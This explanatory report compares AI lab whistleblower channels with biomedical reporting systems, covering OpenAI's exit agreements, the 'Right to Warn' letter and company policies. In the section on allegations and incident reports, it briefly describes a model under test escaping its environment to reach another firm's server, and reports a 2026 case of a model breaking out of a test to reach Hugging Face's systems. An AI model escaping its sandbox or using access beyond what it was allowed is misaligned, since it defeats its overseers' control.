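# Whistleblower Channels for AI Lab Employees Compared with Reporting Mechanisms in Biomedicine

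## How a reporting channel works

A reporting channel is a way for people who know of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to report it to someone with the power to act on it. Examples include hospital hotlines and the offices of financial regulators that take tips from bank staff. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems took up the subject late. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Since then, staff, companies and legislators have argued over how AI employees may report danger, and to whom. Biomedicine, meaning medical research and the care and products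 that result, has run reporting systems for decades, some for accusations and some for accidents, so it is an obvious place to look for examples to follow.

### People, routes and contracts

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation they work for or with. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, applies this broadly, covering contractors' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers, people who have left, and job applicants who learned something during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

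Whistleblowers have three routes. An internal channel stays within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. An external channel leads to a public authority outside it. Public disclosure means taking the concern to the press or the public. People often move from one route to another. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and compared each person's first report with the last. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside it, including journalists as well as authorities. Thirty famous cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, but an earlier study that did not favour famous cases also found that people moved from internal to external reporting.

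Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or loss of company shares. The European Union's definition includes omissions, so withholding a promotion can count. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the figure is a range because the record was unclear in some cases. Harassment was somewhat more common than unjust dismissal.

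Two kinds of contract can silence a person before any retaliation. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, is a promise to keep certain information secret. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public facts. An engineer who leaves with only a confidentiality agreement may still say that her old employer's published safety record is poor, but not if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement. The U.S. *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines the two clauses separately and stops courts from enforcing either one if the parties agreed to it before the dispute arose, but it applies only to disputes over sexual harassment or assault, not to an employee's concerns about an AI model. The 2024 dispute at OpenAI was over a non-disparagement agreement, which a departing researcher refused to sign although nearly 2 million dollars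 of his equity was at stake.

### At-will employment

Retaliation is easier in the United States than in most countries because of at-will employment. An employer may dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason that is not illegal or for no reason, and the employee may leave just as freely. The employer may also cut pay or benefits without notice. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, employment is presumed to be at-will in every state except Montana. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, such as poor performance or misconduct. Individual contracts and union agreements can change the rule, though companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff.

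An American whistleblower therefore starts with no protection and has to find an exception. The most widely recognised exception made by courts, the public policy exception, can help an employee whose employer dismisses them for reporting a violation of the law, but most states that accept it recognise only policies written into their constitutions and statutes. In an undated overview, NCSL counts about seventeen states with statutes that protect private-sector employees who report an employer's wrongdoing, a number that may have changed. Elsewhere, an employee has to search federal and state laws on workplace safety, pollution, accounting fraud and discrimination for one that applies. There is no single federal whistleblower law, and a bill written for AI employees was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For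 Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Under Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), employers need good cause to dismiss someone after the probationary period and may never dismiss a person for reporting a violation of public policy. But the state caps damages at four years of lost wages and benefits.

At-will employment also makes retaliation hard to prove. The employer doesn't need a reason to fire someone, so it can give any lawful one, and the employee has to show that the real reason was the report. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a new federal law, cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the discrimination. An outsider cannot tell from this which account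 is right, and an employer that had fired someone for a legitimate reason would face the same doubt.

### Five questions to put to any channel

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, break the design of whistleblower protection for AI into a few choices: whom it covers, which topics qualify, and where a report may go. With two more, on protection and on follow-up, the choices make a set of questions that fits a hospital as well as an AI company:

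1. Who may report?
2. What may they report?
3. To whom?
4. With what protection?
5. What happens next?

Most existing private-sector protections cover all of an organisation's employees. The hard cases are contractors and other outsiders with inside knowledge. According to Bommasani and colleagues, wider coverage reveals more problems, but a developer may have to build extra channels and legal arrangements to handle the reports.

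What an employee reports matters more in AI than in most industries. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts. A company that releases a model without the tests its own safety policy requires may have taken a serious risk without breaking any law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and an employee who reports the release may have no protection. The EU's whistleblower directive goes a little further and includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers. US federal employees can also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety that breaks no rule, but private-sector employees have no general equivalent.

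A channel's rules may also set the order in which a person must use the routes. The European directive lets a whistleblower go straight to the authority, but member states must encourage people to report internally first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Companies have a legitimate interest in where reports go, because a report about an AI model can contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

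Legal protection usually depends on what the whistleblower believed when reporting. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time, but keeps the protection if it turns out to be false. Reports can be confidential, meaning the recipient knows who sent them but must not reveal the name, or anonymous, meaning the recipient does not know. The directive requires internal channels to keep the reporter's identity confidential but lets each country decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports.

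Outsiders see least of what happens after a report arrives. Under the European rules, an organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that, tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. An authority has the same limits, but can take up to six months to respond in justified cases. American practice can be much less personal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, pays rewards to whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties. According to SEC figures cited by Beri and Baker, it received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year, and 47 people received an award. The number of awards does not measure how many tips the staff found useful, since an award depends on a successful case and can follow years later, but the number of tips gives an idea of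 how much sorting a popular channel requires.

### Allegations and incident reports

Biomedicine and AI companies both need two kinds of reporting that are easy to confuse. An allegation channel lets people accuse a person or institution of wrongdoing. An incident report is a notice, often required by law, that an institution sends to an authority after an accident or harm. Four invented cases show the difference.

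A technician in a hospital laboratory notices that the blood-test results in a senior researcher's published paper do not match the readings stored in the machine. She takes both sets of numbers to the hospital's research integrity officer and names the researcher. This is an allegation, and the officer has to decide whether to open an inquiry. A month later, a tube of bacteria shatters in the same laboratory's centrifuge, and two people may have breathed in the spray, although everyone had followed the rules. The hospital sends the authority an incident report that gives the organism, the time, the number of people exposed and their treatment.

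At an AI company, an engineer discovers that her team leader removed the failed runs from a safety test before the results went to the committee that approves releases. She makes an allegation against him through the company hotline. In another team, a model under test finds a flaw in its closed environment and connects to another firm's server. Engineers shut the test down, and the company sends an incident report to the state.

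California has required large AI developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Medical reporting systems are much older. Doctors and drug companies use the term "adverse events", while transport regulators say "incidents". Two well-known American systems for reporting adverse events are MedWatch, which covers drugs and medical devices, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System.

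| | Allegation channel | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Usually staff, sometimes contractors and former staff | Usually the institution; some systems also take reports from users or the public |
| What may they report? | Wrongdoing | An accident, harm or malfunction, with or without fault |
| To whom? | A manager, integrity officer, board committee or public authority | A public authority |
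| With what protection? | A ban on retaliation, often with confidentiality | Sometimes confidentiality or limited immunity from penalties |
| What happens next? | Someone investigates the accused | The authority looks for causes and patterns, and may warn others |

Incident reporting and allegation channels each cover some of the other's failures. Incident reporting relies on institutions to notice and admit their own accidents, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even where the law requires a report, as with reactions to vaccines. If an institution hides an accident, an employee can reveal the cover-up by making an allegation. Allegations arrive one at a time, whereas an authority that collects hundreds of incident reports can spot a device fault that no single hospital would recognise as a pattern.

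Neither system is well suited to warnings about accidents that have not happened yet. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They conclude that her legal protection would have been unclear, because there would have been no accident to report yet and quite possibly no broken rule.

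### Why insiders matter, and why biomedicine is the comparison

AI companies know a good deal that outsiders cannot check. They run models for months before release, or use them only internally, and they choose which test results to publish. As a result, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Under one statutory scheme that the paper examines, a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the rules, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. Published information fills some of the gap. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on openness, and they averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. Outside testers find many faults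 once a model is on the market, so insiders matter most before then.

As in AI labs, staff in biomedicine are specialists, and it often takes another specialist to see that something is wrong. The evidence is also out of public reach, in laboratory notebooks, patient records and trial databases. If the work goes badly, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in it, such as patients who take a drug or neighbours of a laboratory that works with dangerous germs. An unsafe AI model could likewise hurt people who have never used it.

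The two fields also differ in ways that limit the comparison. Governments pay for much of biomedical research and can attach conditions to the money. American institutions that take public health funding, for example, must follow a set procedure for investigating misconduct. Private companies build most of the large AI models, so governments mostly lack this leverage over them. They have less of it over drug companies too, which spend their own money but need the regulator's approval to sell. Medicine has also had decades to settle its ethical rules. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out principles for research on human beings, in 1964, and a nurse who sees a doctor enrol a patient in a trial without consent knows what the doctor has done wrong. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no text of similar standing to cite, and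 Bommasani and colleagues call AI an immature technology with immature norms. The US Food and Drug Administration traces its powers to an act of 1906. AI has no federal equivalent, and the bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports had not yet become law, as Tam notes.

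## The case for a right to warn the public

The demand for a right to warn grew out of a dispute over severance papers at OpenAI. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. This equity vests, or becomes theirs, over time, and they normally keep vested equity after leaving. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could not sell their equity on the stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, and OpenAI decided who could take part.

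### The exit agreements

OpenAI told departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who signed could not acknowledge that it existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the equity provision dated from 2019.

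Some departing employees had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee found a lawyer and declined the first agreement. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not join future tender offers unless he signed. If he refused, he would keep equity he had no way to sell, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

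Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. Time put the equity at stake at about 2 million dollars, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so his refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal what he had learned there.

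Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned release. Futurism pointed out that this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, which Gizmodo took as evidence that he had known. Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. His signature proves that he had the chance to read the clause, though a chief executive may well sign such papers without reading them.

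The argument over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI gave way on 23 May 2024, the day after Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer faced questions from staff, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) recounts. In a memo, it promised former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", NBC Los Angeles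 reported. A mutual clause binds both sides, so the company could not waive it alone. The release therefore covered "a majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

It was less clear how firmly the release bound OpenAI. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected former employees' accounts of the emails they received. One email announced a release, but in others OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a statement of present intention. Beth Barnes, a former employee who now runs the AI testing organisation METR, noted that her agreement could change only in writing signed by both parties. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so he did not dare mention his release in public until he had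 asked OpenAI for permission. But Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, was confident that the retraction was wide. All of the roughly half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the change later told her that OpenAI had released them.

OpenAI kept its control over tender offers. CNBC found that in at least two of them, former employees could sell no more than $2 million in shares, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. The company said it expected former employees to keep selling at the same price wherever they worked, but it did not promise never to exclude its critics. Former employees can depend on the company in this way for years. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity, which he could not yet sell, was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He did not complain of limits on what he could say, but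 anyone in his position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts in June 2024, after the company had promised to change its exit papers. On 1 July they sent a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The letter became public on 13 July, when The Washington Post reported on a copy from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

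The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's agreements kept employees from taking concerns to federal regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the SEC to enforce its existing rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from reporting concerns to regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, calls the contracts illegal, as one would expect from the complainants' lawyers. The complaint concerned the right to use an external channel and did not depend on whether any AI model was dangerous. It could go to the SEC because the contracts themselves might have broken a rule.

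In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many employees since 2023 had asked its permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He wanted answers by 15 August.

Little is known about the outcome of the complaint. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had responded. The newspaper could not find out whether the agency had opened an investigation, and the SEC did not answer its questions. None of this reporting records a finding or a penalty, so the complaint is evidence that insiders thought the contracts were unlawful, but it does not establish whether they were right.

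### The letter and its four principles

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He said that he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed it. The letter is good evidence that some insiders were afraid to speak, but it is weak evidence of how many, because the signatories were a tiny part of the companies' staff.

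The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed, explained them with mostly invented examples in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his view, the principles differ mainly in the kind of information they cover.

1. *No agreements against criticism.* A company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This covers opinions and public facts only. Saunders's example of a breach is a real one, OpenAI's threat to cancel the vested equity of leavers who would not sign.

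2. *An anonymous process.* Current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, without any of them learning who had reported. Confidential information could pass through this channel. Saunders wants a report to reach all the recipients at once, so that no single one can bury it. His example of a bad process is a telephone line to one board member who can tell who is calling.

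3. *A culture of open criticism.* Employees could discuss risks with the public as well, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defines these as information that another organisation could use to copy the system. A company's internal discussions about whether to bother making its models fair are confidential, but they do not help anyone build a model, so an employee could talk about them. He also counts it as a breach to fire someone for a research paper that criticises the industry using only public information.

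4. *No retaliation for public disclosure when other processes have failed.* An employee could publish even confidential information about a risk, though no more of it than necessary. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would have to try it first. Until then they would keep their freedom to go to the public.

The signatories did not define "adequate" or "failed". Saunders partly fills this gap with the example of an employee who reports a concern, gets no reply within a 30-day limit and then speaks to a journalist. That case is easy, but it is harder to judge one where an employee receives a prompt, reasoned answer and disagrees with it, because she may think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked.

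Barnes doubted that non-disparagement agreements had been the main obstacle. In her experience, confidentiality agreements did more to silence people, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside the company. She also mentioned many researchers' wish to remain neutral experts, and informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. If she is right, OpenAI's reversal removed the most offensive restriction but left more effective ones in place.

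### How the argument works

The signatories first argue that developers have information about their models' abilities, safeguards and likely harms that outsiders lack, and that in 2024 they had only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. This is the strongest part of the case. In July 2024, for example, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, as Grassley recounts in his letter. An outsider could have seen the launch date but not how the tests went. The claim about weak duties is now slightly out of date, since California requires large developers to report critical incidents.

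The letter, however, described no specific hidden danger, which prompted Platformer's headline *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do anything a human can do on a computer. This was an insider's judgement of the company's priorities, and readers could not check it. The signatories may have stayed so general because of confidentiality agreements, or because they had nothing more specific to reveal.

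The signatories then claim that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that not all of them will voluntarily share what they know. Later events mostly support them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The same report, from September 2026, shows that OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though the company said it was working on one. Companies do talk openly about AI risk in general, and their leaders have often encouraged staff to do the same, so the signatories' claim is more convincing for specific, embarrassing facts, such as a failed test.

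They also argue that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. When the letter appeared, US law had some useful exceptions, including rules that protect reports to the SEC, but none was written for AI. A California law in force since January 2026 has begun to fill the gap by protecting certain employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was well drafted, but that a team might not get enough time to carry it out properly. An employee who noticed that the company had broken its commitment would have "no one to turn to but the company itself".

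All this supports a channel outside the company more strongly than a right to go to the press. If dangerous conduct is legal, a legislature can regulate it, and employees can then report it to the regulator. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made a similar link between regulation and the right to report. The signatories partly accept this. They describe employees as among the few people who can hold the companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight", and they want staff to use an adequate process first if one exists. Their case for public disclosure therefore depends on conditions in 2024, when no such process existed, and each new law that creates one weakens it.

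### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He objected that disclosing confidential information from AI laboratories "can be outright dangerous", and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to make disclosures on their own judgement. He thought a narrower request, for freedom to discuss risks without confidential material, would have been enough.

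Trade secrets are the simplest example of the problem. The letter protects them in everyday criticism, and Saunders considers it a clear abuse for an employee to post intellectual property online without first trying the anonymous process. But the letter makes no exception for trade secrets when employees go public as a last resort, after other processes have failed. In that case, Saunders would let them disclose any confidential information relevant to their concern. Companies would have to trust each employee to decide how much was necessary, and competitors could use whatever the employee disclosed.

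Warning the public about poor security is harder, because the facts that make a warning convincing may also help an attacker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he wrote a memo on how poorly the company protected its research secrets and its model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this and later told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. If his account is accurate, it shows why staff might distrust internal channels. But publishing the memo would have been reckless, because it would have shown thieves the company's weaknesses. An outside body able to receive secrets would have suited his case much better than a newspaper.

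Achiam also feared that employees would take ordinary disagreements to the press. Saunders defines a "risk-related concern" as any argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, without requiring that the harm be serious or likely. This does little to address Achiam's fear, since a dispute over whether a chatbot flatters its users too much would qualify. Saunders does exclude some misuse, such as using the company's openness to complain about a manager, and he says that the principles are not finished laws. A threshold like the "substantial and specific danger" test for US federal employees would address more of the objection than a good-faith requirement can.

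Another objection concerns trust inside the company. Achiam predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to denounce a launch afterwards. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had sought her views on ethical problems before a launch, knowing she might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will welcome an internal critic, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would welcome one who might also publish their confidential documents, which was Achiam's worry.

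Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, replied differently. They said the letter's purpose was to get a proper reporting procedure built and used. A company has little reason to build a good one if it faces no consequences for failing to, and the possibility of public disclosure gives it a reason. If the procedure is fair and responsive, Saunders added, nobody should ever need to go public.

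Mowshowitz supported the letter's other three principles but thought the promise not to retaliate for public disclosure went too far. He preferred something closer to civil disobedience, in which an employee breaks confidentiality if the danger is grave enough and accepts the consequences. He would at least protect that employee from being sued or blackballed, but he saw dismissal as a separate matter. He also doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and at-will employment makes that doubt hard to answer. The letter's method is as much a weakness as its aims, because a voluntary commitment relies on the company to restrain itself when it has the most reason to retaliate.

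### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its contracts under pressure from the press, before the letter appeared. It dropped the non-disparagement clause and a term in its joining agreements that threatened the vested equity of anyone dismissed "for cause", including for breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited the company for this but noted that it could still dismiss and sue anyone who disclosed confidential information. OpenAI replied to the letter with a general statement that it welcomed "rigorous debate" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Google declined to comment.

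Anthropic, where Nanda had once worked, already had an anonymous hotline by June 2024, according to Askell. Employees could use it to report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, even if no crime was involved. Askell did not describe any way for hotline reports to reach a regulator or an independent organisation, which the signatories had also asked for.

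Former OpenAI staff have since criticised the company openly, including the twelve who went to court in 2025. Current employees have more to lose, and none of the contract changes announced in 2024 allowed them to tell the public what they know.

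## The case for company channels and existing law

The companies respond that current employees rarely need to tell the public what they know, because they can tell a colleague who can fix the problem. If that fails, the companies say, employees can go to an authority, and existing law protects them.

Concerns about AI models are often hard to judge from outside. Suppose an engineer sees that a model has done badly on a test of whether it deceives users. The colleague who wrote the test may know that a badly worded question caused the score, or that earlier results make it look worse. A regulator could need weeks to learn as much. OpenAI (2026) makes this argument in its Raising Concerns Policy, which calls resolving safety concerns "a high context endeavor" and recommends ordinary discussion during research and product launches as the best place for most of them.

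Colleagues can also act at once. If someone has switched off the monitoring on a model that staff use internally, a manager can turn it back on the same afternoon. An outside authority would first have to find out what had happened and whether it had the power to intervene.

The remaining argument for company channels is that they protect secrets. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which current and former employees may do only where the law protects the disclosure. It cited the technology's importance to US national security. An employee can report inside the company without showing model weights or a list of security holes to anyone who doesn't already have access to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's poor security was a sensitive document of this kind.

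Even campaigners for whistleblowers accept much of this. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, urges the companies to publish their policies. It cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That is encouraging, although companies that listen to their staff may also be better run in other ways, and fines measure lawbreaking rather than danger.

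The argument from existing law has some independent support. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that California already protects employees who report a breach of any law. A new statute that protected AI staff only for reporting lawbreaking would probably be redundant there. But they also want protection for people who report serious dangers that break no law, so they support only part of the companies' position.

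No leading AI company argues that internal channels and existing law are enough. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without informing the company, and in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections. But the companies resist public disclosure. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good their internal channels are and how well the law protects people who use them.

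### What the companies offer

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit papers. The policy was three pages long, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found it so general that it questioned how much of it was public relations. The January 2026 version has 13 pages, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judged that the new version met eight of them at least in part, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when they arrived.

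OpenAI now divides reports into two kinds. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, including intentionally breaching its AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no one has broken a rule. Examples include a gap in testing or a new risk from a model's abilities.

OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns is weaker than its procedure for misconduct, however. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may, but does not have to, pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety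 and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

The division makes some sense, since two people can disagree about a launch without either having done anything wrong. But an engineer might learn that her team has skipped a test that the company's Preparedness Framework requires. If the team did it on purpose, she has reported misconduct and an investigator should collect the evidence. If the team was merely in a hurry, her report may lead only to a review of whether the right managers knew. She probably cannot tell which it was when she reports. AIWI also found no way for her to appeal to the board committee if she disagrees with the result.

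OpenAI uses the same policy against leaks. Its list of misconduct that staff should report includes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks".

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about him go to the president, who is also a founder. An employee who objects to a decision the founders made together therefore has to report it to one of them.

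A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own safety policy also covers only what that policy contains. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models become too dangerous. Employees cannot use such a channel to report a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. OpenAI's channel avoids this problem by covering a broad category of safety concerns, but its procedure is weaker.

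Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish no full whistleblowing policy. Google counts its public code of conduct as one, but the Future of Life Institute does not. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot obtain. Meta is also writing a procedure for AI risks, under which every report would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its employees. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral do not publish a policy either.

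Most of what is known about these three companies' systems comes from codes of conduct and the companies' responses to the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) and its 2026 successor.

| | Who may report? | What may they report? | To whom? | With what protection? | What happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, interns, contractors | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, hotline; any public authority | Anonymous hotline; ban on retaliation for good-faith reports | Misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety concerns: no deadline |
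| Anthropic | Staff and board members, apparently also research partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Anonymous hotline; ban on retaliation | Investigation, with no published deadline |
| Google | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Breaches of law or safety framework; other safety concerns | Board, ethics officer, Legal, HR, outside third party, public authority | Anonymous reports; ban on listed forms of retaliation | By its own account, reply in 7 days and outcome in 90 |
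| Meta | People whom its unpublished policy covers | Breaches of its code; AI risks under a procedure still in draft | Hotline; for AI risks, a governance team and senior AI managers | Confidential or anonymous reports; ban on retaliation | No published deadline |
| xAI | Employees | Breaches of law | Manager, HR, Legal, public authority | Anonymous reports, with no stated technical safeguards; ban on retaliation | No deadline |

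### How good are they?

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Four of the five have improved since the previous round in 2025, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored just under 5 and Meta scored 2.2.

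The order of the top three means little. Google publishes no full policy but still scored higher than OpenAI, because the institute gives credit for what companies say in its survey. Some of Google's answers are hard to reconcile. In 2025, when asked about employees who take a concern outside the company, for example to accredited journalists, it chose the option that they are "broadly protected", but it also said that its confidentiality clauses limit public disclosure. The institute still gave Google full marks in 2026 for protecting people who go to the media responsibly. According to AIWI, a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands put Google among the bottom three.

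The institute also seems to have wrongly given OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline through which investigators can question a reporter without learning the reporter's identity. The gap between xAI and the others is too large for such mistakes to explain, though part of it reflects missing information, which counts as zero. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

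None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its system works, for example by counting reports, retaliation cases or satisfied reporters. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has promised to monitor its channel and has shared some figures informally in a review with METR, the testing organisation, but it does not report regularly. The argument for internal channels is that they fix problems quickly, but the companies have published almost nothing that would let anyone check this.

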